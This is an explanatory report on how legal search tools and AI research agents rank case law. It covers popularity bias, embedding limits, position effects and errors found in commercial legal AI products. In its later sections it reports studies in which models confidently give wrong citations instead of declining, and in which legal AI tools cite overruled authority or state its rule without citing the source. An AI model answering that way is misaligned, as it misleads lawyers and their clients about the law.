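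An agent that runs more searches has more chances to find a case like *Ruiz*. If each search had a 40% chance of putting it among the passages the model reads, and the searches were independent, at least one of three would find it 78% of the time. In practice the searches are not independent, because the first ranking affects what the agent searches for next. An agent that reads *Harmon* first may then search for other decisions on the one-day rule, and so collect more cases like *Harmon*. Or it may read a later opinion that mentions *Ruiz* and look the case up by name.

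The agent also determines when to stop searching, a decision lawyers used to make. Like the defence lawyers in Blair and Maron's test, who stopped far too early, it has only the results of its searches to go on. Pang and colleagues trained their agent partly by rewarding it for avoiding unnecessary searches, which saves money but could also teach it to stop early.

### What the services disclose

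Outsiders know much less about how commercial products rank cases. *Case law retrieval* (2022), a review of thirty years of work, found that published research on ranking case law lagged behind research on search in general. It suggested that this was probably because commercial providers chose not to publish.

The products in use are mostly commercial. Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, reports a survey of more than 500 firms by the International Legal Technology Association. The firms were asked which AI tools they were using or exploring, and 76% named Microsoft 365 Copilot, 44% CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, 44% Anthropic's Claude, 43% the legal assistant Harvey and 26% Lexis+ AI. Half said they had fully deployed Westlaw Advantage, Thomson Reuters' newest version of Westlaw, among their lawyers.

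CourtListener gives one of the fullest accounts of how its search ranks cases. Besides the features already described, Free Law Project discloses that it adds nearly 1,000 synonyms to keyword searches and gives extra credit for words that appear in a case's name or close together in its text. According to the model description published in November 2025, the search by meaning has no reranking step. The site's overview doesn't give the size of each boost, which matters because a boost of 6% was enough to reverse the order in the invented example. However, Free Law Project's *Semantic Search API* (2025) lets anyone download the embeddings of its case law, so a researcher can calculate the similarity scores directly. Developers have been able to build the search by meaning into their own products since November 2025, and Free Law Project's *Semantic Search on CourtListener* (2026) announced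 it for the website in May 2026.

Thomson Reuters describes the tools its agents use in more detail than how they rank results. In *Thomson Reuters Is Changing Legal Research Forever*, Dahn (2025), who heads product management for Westlaw, introduced Deep Research, an agent that works through a legal question in several steps. Dahn wrote that it uses several Westlaw features at once, including Key Numbers, the KeyCite citator and the notes that editors attach to statutes. Key Numbers are headings that West's editors devised for printed digests, so a lawyer who never opens a digest may still receive cases because an editor filed them under a particular key number.

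Thomson Reuters' legal research agent follows citations from case to case and takes about ten minutes to produce its longest reports, according to ZenML's *Agentic AI for Legal Research* (2025), which summarises an article by the company's researchers. Thomson Reuters' *Use Deep Research* says customers can follow step-by-step notes on the agent's work, and warns them not to rely on its reports without further research. After each change to the product, staff retest it on 150 to 200 standard questions with known answers, according to Thomson Reuters' *From authority to insight*. These accounts don't explain how the tools order cases or how much weight they give to a court or a citation.

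*Quick Check* (Thomas, Vacek and colleagues, 2020), a Thomson Reuters paper, describes how a Westlaw feature suggests cases that a draft brief has missed. The feature searches about 12 million opinions, limited to the courts whose cases the brief cites. It also looks for cases that other opinions and briefs cite alongside the same authorities, and for cases that Westlaw users opened, saved or printed in the same sessions. Models trained on more than 10,000 examples graded by lawyers then rank the results, partly by how recent each case is.

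On a test set of nearly 500 briefs, lawyers would have found 39% of the suggestions highly relevant and almost none irrelevant, but only 67% of the arguments in those briefs received at least one highly relevant case. COHUBICOL's *Westlaw Edge*, a review by a European research project on computational law, noted that nobody outside the company knew which of its published research systems ran in its products. The 2020 paper also doesn't show that Deep Research uses the same signals, such as other lawyers' clicks.

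LexisNexis's December 2025 release also uses agents, one of which splits a lawyer's request into legal questions and answers them from the company's content. LexisNexis promises to retrieve "the most relevant and authoritative information". LawFuel's *LexisNexis Unveils Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) mentions 200 billion documents, "continuous citation and validation signals" and a "legal knowledge graph", a map of connections between legal materials. These phrases suggest that citations and perhaps courts affect the ranking, but not by how much.

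General chatbots can search for cases through connectors, which let them use outside services. Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal in October 2026, and Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts it as the fourth such product in five months, after those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All four supply legal skills and connectors. Microsoft's partners for legal research include Bloomberg Law, Trellis and Descrybe, and it lists Harvey among its partners for specialised legal AI. The outside service normally decides which cases come back and in what order, and the chatbot then chooses among them. Two lawyers who put the same question to the same chatbot could receive different cases because their firms had connected it to different databases.

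## Which cases does this ranking favour, and which does it leave out?

Because vendors disclose so little about their rankings, most of the evidence on which cases these methods favour comes from research systems. Some tests used court decisions, but others used web pages, Wikipedia or made-up documents, and those results may not carry over to law. The bias with the best evidence in law is the popularity effect, the tendency of a ranking to favour cases that courts already cite often, beyond what their content warrants.

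### Learning from what judges cited

Researchers compare search systems on a test collection, which contains queries, documents, and a list of the documents relevant to each query. Paying lawyers to assess thousands of cases is expensive, so legal collections usually take past decisions as the queries and count a case as relevant if the decision cited it. In the Canadian collections that Donabauer and Kruschwitz used, for example, a relevant case is one that the query case can reference as a precedent. Tuning a system on such a collection makes it better at predicting citations, which is not quite the same as finding every case that would help.

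*Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) describes the cases a judge cites as a non-exhaustive list that shows only one judge's reasoning. *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) shows how much such a list can leave out. Its collection comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union and combines the Court's citations with earlier assessments by two legal experts, who had read the ten paragraphs that an embedding model ranked highest for each query paragraph. In the part of the collection meant for tuning, the experts agreed that 409 paragraphs stated the same rule as the query paragraph, word for word or in another form. The Court had cited only 78 of them, so a collection built from citations alone would have counted the other 331 as wrong answers.

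The citations may also reflect earlier search tools. Rampisela and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, in which judges search the EU's legal database, cite the cases at the top of the results, and so supply the "right" answers for the next system. They did not measure how often this happens.

People favour popular cases even without software. *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery* (2017) found that a high-quality legal opinion was about ten times as likely to be cited as a low-quality one with the same exposure. But the study used the same measure for quality and popularity, and did not try to separate them. Citations are certainly concentrated. *AutoLAW* (2021) extracted the passages that US federal opinions quote from earlier cases and found that fewer than 0.5% of them received 19% of the citations. A system that ranked passages only by how often they had been cited would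 therefore get a fair number of answers right.

### How far citation counts go

In *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, Liu, Liu and Tan (2026) measured how many correct answers a system gets by ranking cases by fame alone. Their main test used 3,231 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from 2018 to 2022. For each judgment, the system received only the facts and had to find the earlier cases that the Court cited. The table shows the share of those cases that each method found.

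| Ranking method | First 50 results | First 100 | First 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation count alone | 12% | 15% | 39% |
| BM25 | 23% | 29% | 62% |
| BM25 and citation count | 28% | 36% | 71% |
| BM25 and the words of earlier citing cases | 40% | 51% | 80% |

Ranking by citation count ignores the facts of the case, so it returns almost the same list for every query. That list of 1,000 cases still contained 39% of the cases the Court went on to cite. A random list of the same length would have contained roughly 7%, since the collection has 15,729 cases.

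According to *Case law retrieval*, people searching case law are willing to look at about the top 20 results, so a list of 1,000 is much longer than they would read. Adding citation counts to BM25 improved recall at 50 results and beyond, but it lowered mean average precision, which depends heavily on the first few results, from 10.1 to 9.0. This suggests that heavily cited cases pushed more relevant ones down from the very top.

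Citation counts helped much less on American cases. The second test used 1.84 million US federal opinions. Each query was a passage from an opinion with a citation removed, and the system had to find the cited case. Counts alone found about 9% of the missing cases in the first 1,000 results, compared with 55% for BM25. Liu and colleagues then tried 51 weightings of BM25 and citation counts, including each alone, on 2,000 practice queries. The best one gave citation counts no weight. An earlier version of the test, with a fixed weight for counts, had shown a gain of about two points, so the effect is small but may not be zero.

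The researchers suggest that the difference may come from how densely the cases cite each other. The European court applies one human rights convention, and 14 earlier cases had cited the typical relevant case in that collection. The American opinions cover all of federal law, and a famous ruling on criminal sentencing doesn't help someone with a copyright question. If this is right, the popularity effect should be strongest in narrow collections, where the same leading cases are relevant to most questions.

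### The words of later cases, and a test with hindsight

The last row of the table uses a different signal, the text around citations. For each case, Liu and colleagues collected the passages in which other cases cited it, taking about 500 words around each citation in the European test. They scored these passages against the query with BM25, added up the scores for each case, and merged the result with an ordinary BM25 ranking. The system needed no training, and it found 9 points more of the cited cases than BM25 with citation counts. On the American cases it raised recall in the first 1,000 results from 54% to 70%, and in the first 20 from 19% to 32%, even though the researchers could not identify the source of about a quarter of the queries and used plain BM25 for those.

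This kind of test can easily go wrong if the system reads descriptions of precedents written after the query case. If the query is a 2016 judgment, for example, a 2019 judgment's description of a precedent could improve the ranking, but no lawyer in 2016 could have used it. Earlier studies of the same idea generally set no date limit on these descriptions. Liu and colleagues therefore used only citing cases from before the test period for the European court, and only those from years before that of the query for the American courts.

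A test of the date limit used 2,186 earlier European judgments, from 2015 to 2017. BM25 alone found 69.4% of the cited cases. Adding citing passages of any date raised this to 87.4%, an apparent gain of 18.1 points. Adding only passages that predated each query raised it to 84.8%. The 2.7-point difference, 14.9% of the apparent gain, came from citations not known to predate the query. That percentage applies only to this method, so it can't be used to estimate how much earlier studies overstated their results.

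Ranking cases by the words of the opinions that cite them also favours popular cases, because the method adds up a score for every citing passage. Suppose forty later opinions cite *Harmon*, the invented case with the one-day rule for ice, and two cite *Ruiz*, the invented exception for a leaking gutter. If a query about gutters scores 2 against each passage on *Harmon* and 8 against each passage on *Ruiz*, *Harmon* gets 80 points, *Ruiz* gets 16, and a decision that nobody has cited gets none.

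In one check on the European cases, the researchers shuffled the passages' scores among cases with similar numbers of citations and matching passages. The method kept about 96% of its advantage over BM25 with citation counts, so the number of passages that matched the query mattered far more than how well each one matched. Popularity alone does not explain the gain, because only cases with matching passages were included in the shuffle. In the American collection, attaching the passages to the wrong cases made the results worse than BM25 alone, so the content of the passages clearly mattered there.

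### Preferences that have nothing to do with the question

An embedding model can also favour some texts regardless of the question. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, showed that a model can learn such a preference from its training data. They put the meaningless mark "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others, then trained small embedding models on them. These models had more trouble finding relevant documents without the mark. BM25, which does not learn from such examples, did not.

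They then looked for natural versions of the mark in three high-performing embedding models. These models favoured comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics over niche, fragmentary or highly technical texts. To rule out other explanations, the researchers paired Wikipedia paragraphs that were similar in length and other features but that the models favoured to different degrees. The models still found the favoured paragraphs much more easily, but the gap was considerably smaller with BM25. On some collections, including one of scientific claims, the preference was weak or absent.

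They did not test court opinions. In law, a preference for self-contained summaries would help an opinion that sets out a whole area of doctrine before reaching a decision, and hurt one that deals with an exception in two paragraphs. A model trained on citations might also learn the typical features of much-cited opinions. Free Law Project's model for CourtListener was trained on questions that GPT-4o wrote about individual passages, so it could have different preferences.

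The geometry of embeddings also biases ranking towards hubs, which are texts whose embeddings are close to those of very many queries, often because they lie near the centre of the collection. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that hubs become more pronounced when embeddings have more dimensions, and that they can appear in the results of many unrelated queries.

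*HypRAG* (2026), which proposes a new kind of embedding, measured how many of 100,000 web passages appeared in the top ten results for any of 6,980 queries. Those results had only 69,800 places, so at least 30% of the passages could not appear. With a conventional embedding model, 74% never appeared. A variant that took each passage's embedding from a single summary token did far worse, with about 2,550 passages filling all the places. The new method left out 62%. Some concentration is normal because web users ask about some subjects more than others, but the differences between models show that much of it depends on how engineers build the embeddings.

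*The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) argues that texts on popular topics can have a similar effect, surrounding a niche text and pushing it out of the shortlist that a language model reads. In its mathematical model, a text's chance of being the nearest match falls exponentially as more texts surround it.

All of this evidence comes from general retrieval. A likely hub in case law would be a passage that recites a routine standard, such as the test for deciding a case without a trial, because thousands of opinions contain nearly the same words. A vendor could easily check whether such passages take up places in legal search results.

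### Lists that an embedding cannot produce

Some combinations of documents can never rank highest together, however the user phrases the question. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, each document would effectively be a point on a circle, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. If documents A, B, C and D were placed around the circle in that order, the two closest to any question would always be neighbours, so A and C could never be the top two results. Only four of the six possible pairs could be.

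Longer embeddings allow more combinations, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that there is always a limit. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents some question must rank that set above all the rest, by a gap of at least 2γ in cosine similarity. Then the number of dimensions d, which is the length of the embedding, must satisfy:

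d ≥ ln C(n, k) ÷ ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents. For ten million documents and a gap of 0.2, d must be at least 61 for sets of ten, 521 for sets of a hundred, and 4,257 for sets of a thousand. CourtListener's embeddings have 768 numbers, enough to satisfy the formula for sets of ten or a hundred but not a thousand. Real requirements are higher. When the researchers let a computer place the points freely, with no language involved, it needed more than 18 dimensions to produce every pair from 100 documents, while the theorem's minimum is 4.

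They also built a simple test from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. The leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to find even 20% of the answers in their first 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the answers in its top two results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 at once, answered every question correctly.

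The theorem applies to law as it does to any subject, but it concerns the ability to return every possible combination of documents, and lawyers never need most of them. Weller and colleagues say they cannot predict which kinds of combination a model will fail on. The combinations lawyers need could well be among the hard ones, because the cases often share a legal distinction rather than a topic. For example, a tenant's lawyer wants decisions in which the landlord caused the hazard, whether it was ice, a broken lift or a collapsed ceiling. Nobody has shown how often this limit affects legal searches. Merging the results with those from BM25 and reranking them should reduce the problem, and an agent can search for *Harmon* and *Ruiz* separately.

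The scoring formula can impose another geometric limit. Some systems score documents by the dot product of embeddings without scaling them to the same length. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, notes that under this scoring some documents can never be the nearest match to any question. Cosine similarity avoids this by ignoring length.

### Negation and superseded law

"The landlord is liable for ice on shared steps" and "the landlord is not liable for ice on shared steps" state opposite rules in almost the same words. BM25 barely distinguishes them because "not" is so common. If it appears in 990,000 of a million opinions, its rarity score is about 0.01, compared with 3.0 for "landlord" in the earlier example. An embedding model can in principle represent the difference, but it is likely to place two passages on the same narrow topic close together even when they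 disagree.

This ranking is useful to a lawyer with time to read the cases on both sides, since a careful search should find them. It becomes a problem when the search keeps only a few passages and they all come from the wrong side, or from law that has since changed.

*Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) describes an example from the Czech Constitutional Court. In 2006 and 2007, different panels of the court disagreed about whether the right against self-incrimination protects suspects from fines for refusing to help with the collection of DNA samples. The court settled the question in 2010 through a rare procedure. According to the study, a search on the subject should return both the early and the later decisions. But because all these decisions address the same issue, their similarity to the search query does not show which rule is in force.

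Test collections do little to correct this. If a query comes from a 1970 opinion that cited the Supreme Court's *Schwinn* rule on resale restrictions, *Schwinn* counts as a right answer, even though the Court abandoned the rule in 1977. A model trained on that query learns to connect resale restrictions with an abandoned rule. Expert labels may have the same gap, because the experts in *LegalPincite* did not mark a paragraph as irrelevant merely because the law had since developed. Citation counts don't help much either, since an overruled case keeps its old citations and gains new ones from opinions that explain why it is no longer good law.

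None of these studies measured how often a legal search system confuses a rule with its opposite, or ranks an overruled case above the one that replaced it. It is reasonable to infer from how the methods work that these errors occur, but their frequency in law is unknown. Commercial products can limit the harm by checking results against a citator, which records how later decisions have treated a case. This check can flag *Schwinn* as overruled, but it can't restore the newer case if the search has already dropped it.

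### Length and wording

Long judgments have caused problems in legal retrieval tests. Judgments in the final test collection of *LegalPincite* average about 4,100 words, but the three rerankers that Rampisela and colleagues tried read at most about 380 words. For one of them, that limit included the query. When the task was to find whole judgments, all three rerankers worsened the results of a simple word-matching formula, lowering its score from 0.447 to between 0.262 and 0.312 on a scale from 0 to 1.

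Cutting judgments short can't be the whole explanation, because the rerankers also did worse on single paragraphs, which average about 84 words. Nobody had trained the three models on this collection, although one had already learned to find past cases from Canadian judgments. The comparison also used a small subset of queries. Elganayni and Saleh found that an off-the-shelf reranker improved answers about human rights cases by about 1.5 percentage points on their measure of citation support. Training it on their own data improved the answers more. A reranker may therefore improve results for one court's judgments and worsen them for another's.

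On paragraphs, BM25 was as good as any other word-matching formula. When both the query and the documents were whole judgments, it put a cited case in its first ten results for only 25% of queries, while the other three formulas did so for at least 82%. The paper does not explain this gap, but it shows that a standard method can fail badly on documents of a different length.

Tests based on citations probably overestimate how well word matching works. A paragraph that cites an earlier judgment often quotes or paraphrases it, so the two share vocabulary, but lawyers rarely search with quotations from a case they haven't found yet. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) makes this point about its own tests on the EU court, and adds that the overestimate may be larger for courts with very routine language. For such courts, word matching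 should favour judgments that repeat the standard formula over those that state the same rule in different words.

Embedding models also depend on wording. Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, notes that earlier research has found them sensitive to how a query is phrased and to the type of document, though that evidence is from general retrieval. In law, the clearest sign comes from Liu and colleagues' American test. A general embedding model, used without further training, found 52% of the missing cases in its first 1,000 results, slightly fewer than BM25, and it had to cut off the ends of 30% of the passages.

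### Cases missing from the collection

Collections of court opinions have well-documented gaps. *One U.S. District Court's Lonely Gesture Toward Open Access and Medium-Neutral Citation* (2017) reported that the US government's free archive of federal opinions covered only 49 of the 94 district courts, and those to varying depths. The federal court in New Hampshire had its own searchable database, but ten percent or more of its opinions were missing. The gaps were worst for prisoners' lawsuits and Social Security appeals, which magistrate judges usually resolved in a report that another judge then adopted in a short order. Coverage may well have improved since then.

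The missing tenth of New Hampshire opinions was spread unevenly across types of case. A prisoner's lawyer who relied on that database would have missed far more than a company's lawyer in a contract dispute.

Current research collections have gaps too. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026), a test collection built from the UK National Archives, notes that some courts, periods and cited cases are unavailable there. Rampisela and colleagues left out 155 EU judgments that were not online and removed the paragraphs that existed only in French, about 5% of the total. Systems tuned on such collections are not tuned on the missing cases, even if a vendor's own collection includes them. None of these sources measured whether the gaps changed what courts cite.

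### What a model remembers

A language model can also name cases from memory, without any search. It learns by predicting text, and that text will have mentioned a case like *MacPherson v. Buick* in thousands of opinions, articles and textbooks, and an obscure one perhaps once. We should expect the model to recall famous cases more reliably, and to name them when it is uncertain.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search on material from 1,000 recent American opinions. Each model read a research question based on an opinion and had to list the authorities the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. Twenty of the 21 gave a specific but unreliable answer in more than 94% of their failures, instead of declining to answer. Instructions to express uncertainty reduced these confident errors but did not produce more correct citations.

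The test was strict, since a model had to reproduce the volume and page numbers of the cases this particular court had cited, and a real, suitable case could count as wrong. Most of the models also date from 2025 or earlier. The larger problem for the question of bias is that the benchmark does not compare famous cases with obscure ones. It shows that memory is a poor source of authorities, at least in those models, but not how far memory favours well-known cases. That bias is expected from how models learn, but it has not been tested directly in law.

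### Apt cases that keywords miss

Search by meaning can also work against the popularity effect. Unless engineers add citation counts or train on citations, an embedding model scores a case that nobody has cited the same way it scores a landmark. It can also match texts that share no vocabulary. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in their 46 descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while one embedding model's fell by 39%. BM25 had scored far above most embedding models before the change, and it scored below them afterward. The test did not involve legal texts.

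Keyword search can also spread its results less evenly than trained methods. *T-Retrievability* (2025) compared several search methods on a general collection using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every document appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few documents take nearly all the places. BM25, a keyword method, scored highest at 0.47, and a trained method called Splade scored lowest at 0.39. This doesn't contradict the evidence on hubs or learned preferences, since the studies used different collections and measured different things, but it means that keyword search isn't a neutral baseline.

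Keyword ranking can miss a relevant precedent when its facts differ from those of the new case. In a 2020 judgment about Poland, the European Court of Human Rights considered an applicant who had spent a long time in detention before trial on a charge of belonging to an armed criminal group. One precedent it cited was *Ilijkov v. Bulgaria* (2001), which held that the severity of the expected sentence cannot by itself justify long detention before trial. *Ilijkov* was about customs fraud and forged export papers, so its text shared little vocabulary with the Polish facts, and BM25, a keyword ranking method, ranked it low. Liu and colleagues' method found it because a 2006 judgment had described it in terms of suspicion, charges and the severity of the sentence. But *Ilijkov* is a leading authority, and the method relied on a later citation, so it could not have found an equally apt case that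 nobody had cited.

The best evidence that search by meaning can find uncited but relevant law comes from research on the EU court. Both experts accepted as relevant 331 paragraphs that the Court had not cited, all of which an embedding model had found. BM25 might have found many of them too, and some may come from famous judgments that the Court cited elsewhere, so we cannot tell from this number how many little-cited decisions the model uncovered.

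## Do the model and the lawyer follow the ranking?

A ranking that favours famous cases can still have little effect if the model writing the answer ignores poor matches and the lawyer reading it keeps searching. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether models ignore poor matches, though seldom with legal questions. They have studied how lawyers use the results far less.

### How retrieved cases sway a model

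In one experiment, models deferred to past cases that had no authority over the decision. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like, along with the written policy that was supposed to decide them. The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's on refunds, and wrote 310 requests. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged each request four times, and the researchers kept the 65 that it had both approved and denied. They then showed models each of these close calls beside three past cases that differed from it in only a few details.

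One refund request concerned an Airbnb rental where the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. The policy covered advertised amenities that did not work, but not minor inconveniences. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six tries. The researchers then added three past cases with weaker complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. When all three were listed as denied, DeepSeek never approved the refund. When the researchers changed those outcomes to "approve", it always did.

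The table shows how two changes to the past cases affected approval rates, in percentage points. The first changed the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve". The second replaced weak claims with strong ones and left out the outcomes.

| Model | Outcomes changed to "approve" | Strong past claims instead of weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39 | −24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28 | −22 |
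| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11 | −27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 (no clear effect) | −19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23 | −20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4 (no clear effect) | −13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3 (no clear effect) | −27 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes. In DeepSeek, the effect fell from 39 points to 22 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide. It fell only to 29 with an outright instruction not to rely on past decisions.

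The facts of the past cases influenced all seven models, and strong past claims made approval of a new claim less likely. DeepSeek treated having only ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience when the past cases involved guests with no running water. The models may have inferred from the strong claims what the new one lacked, or the strong claims may have raised the standard for approval. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations. If legal research works the same way, a search that returns three cases of tenants who slipped on steps left icy for a week could make the claim of a tenant who slipped after one day look weak.

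The researchers also let a BM25 search pick the three past cases from a store of 780. Reversing every recorded outcome in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 25 points towards the wrong outcomes, or 16 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear shift, but they agreed with human annotators less often when they saw past cases with the correct outcomes than when they saw no cases, by 20 and 15 points respectively. A legal AI system that gives the model condensed notes on each judgment, as Legal-R1 does, could introduce wrong outcomes by accident.

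A lower court must follow binding precedent, but the past refund decisions in this experiment had no authority, so following them against the policy was a mistake. The experiment is closest to legal questions that a statute governs, or on which the retrieved cases are only persuasive. The effects would probably be smaller for requests that the policy clearly settles.

When a precedent does have authority, models seem to give it more weight than judges do. *Judge AI* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes case that judges and students had decided in an earlier experiment, in versions that varied the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges were more likely than the students to side with a sympathetic defendant, and precedent influenced them less. GPT-4o followed precedent much as the students had. The follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reported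 the same of other leading models. The experiment supplied the precedent, so it did not test whether the model could find it. If a model applies whatever precedents it receives, its decisions depend heavily on the search that supplies them.

### Does a passage's position matter?

Older models often overlooked information in the middle of a long prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document containing the answer was there. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. Each prompt held 20 documents, and the researchers placed the one containing the answer at five different positions. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was about 7 points for the smallest model and 2 for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering were even more consistent.

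Only one document in each of those prompts was useful, whereas a legal search may return a dozen cases that would support the same sentence. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested a choice more like the one in a legal search. A GPT-5.4 agent answered 129 everyday questions by searching the web, with five results per search. It cited 85% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a search and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But search engines put better documents first, so some of that gap would exist even if the order didn't affect what the model cited.

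To separate the effect of order from that of quality, Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of documents that the same search had returned and that supported the same fact. They swapped the two documents' positions, kept everything else the same, and had the model answer again. The model was 7.9 percentage points more likely to cite a document when it ranked above the other document in its pair, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In a second set of 56 pairs, the difference was exactly zero. When the model answered again from identical material, its decision on whether to cite a given document changed about 15% of the time.

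Other experiments have found larger effects of order. *What Gets Cited* (2026) ran 252,000 trials on six models and found that position was one of the four factors that mattered most, along with topic, price and recency. The task may explain the difference. That experiment measured which of two constructed sources a model cited first, while the answers in *CITECHOICE* typically cited six documents. If so, order should matter more when a lawyer asks for the single best case than when they ask for a memo.

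Whether a page appears in the search results matters much more than where it ranks in them. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to commercial questions, mostly about home internet. They then asked the services the same questions again in a way that exposed the searches. Every page that ChatGPT cited came from its own search. What that search retrieved explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%.

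ChatGPT's existing knowledge also affected its searches. It put familiar brands in its queries and favored familiar websites. Agents in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also cited pages from websites that were more popular than those in their search results overall. These findings concern shopping and general web searches, but a legal agent might similarly search for a famous case by name and then favor it among the results, adding to the popularity effect of the ranking itself.

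### Recognising what is missing

A model could make up for a poor ranking by detecting that an important case is missing. The Korean benchmark *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests a similar ability. The model receives the facts of a dispute and a selection of supposedly relevant cases from a list of search results, and must judge whether the selection is right. The correct cases are those the court cited in the original dispute, and the others are unrelated decisions. Three Korean attorneys checked that the wrong answers were plausible.

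Picking precedents was the hardest of the benchmark's four tasks. The 13 models averaged 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, compared with 0.70 for judging summaries of decisions. They did worst, at 0.29, on items testing whether they could detect that a selection left out a key precedent. A model that always said "yes" would score about 0.33 if half the selections were right, so the models probably accepted most of the incomplete selections. In the invented example of the icy steps, such a model would accept *Harmon* without looking for *Ruiz*.

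Most of the 13 models were small, and all had to answer yes or no without lengthy reasoning, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Like most legal test collections, the benchmark treats a court's own citations as the right answer, though another judge might have left some of them out.

Models are better at judging a single case they are given. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from American opinions and briefs, replaced some with wrong ones, and asked models whether the cited text supported the point. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the replacements that came from an unrelated document. When the replacement was another case cited nearby in the same opinion, they caught 74% to 93%. When Verma kept the right case but changed the page, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions. The models tended to accept a page because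 it was on the same topic.

This weakness matters because search results are mostly on the right topic. According to *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), shuffling the retrieved passages gave answers as accurate as arranging them carefully. But for more than 60% of the test questions, the search returned passages that made the answers worse.

### Real cases that did not apply

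The best-known test of commercial legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. It put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4 between March and May 2024. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three.

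The legal products mostly linked to real documents rather than invented ones, but the documents often came from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerned a different statute, or had been overruled. Magesh and colleagues call this inapplicable authority. It contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% from Westlaw, or roughly 6% to 8% of all answers from each product.

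In one example, Lexis+ AI explained when police may search a car for a driver's identification. It relied on *Arturo D.*, a California case, and supported the rule by citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned *Arturo D.* A lawyer who opened *Lopez* would have discovered the error. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made the error harder to catch. The researchers suspected that the product wrote the answer first and then removed citations that its KeyCite citator had flagged, which would leave the bad rule in the answer without its source.

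Later products did better, though on different questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions in July 2025. The products scored 74% to 78% overall, and lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored 69%. The legal products and ChatGPT were equally accurate, at 80%, but the legal products scored 6 points higher on citing relevant and valid sources.

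The test probably understates the problem of inapplicable authority, because each question specified which jurisdiction to search. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and vendors could withdraw before publication. The evaluators judged whether an answer's sources were strong enough, so an answer that cited only *Harmon* could score well if the reference answer did not mention *Ruiz*.

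Chatbots were still making errors on recently changed law in early 2026. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three consumer chatbots on 60 fictional disputes under Indian contract law. Ten concerned a 2018 amendment that made it easier to force a party to carry out a contract, and related recent developments. On those ten, ChatGPT was right 70% of the time, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. On basic questions about forming a contract, all three scored between 80% and 100%. John and colleagues suspect that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the amendment. That is plausible, but ten questions put to closed products cannot establish it.

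### What lawyers and judges do with the results

No published experiment seems to have recorded whether lawyers or judges using an AI research tool open the cited cases, read past the first few, or cite different cases from colleagues working without AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI tools, describes studies of errors by general models and research products, people's preferences between AI and human answers, and automated citation checking, but none that follow a lawyer from the search to the finished brief.

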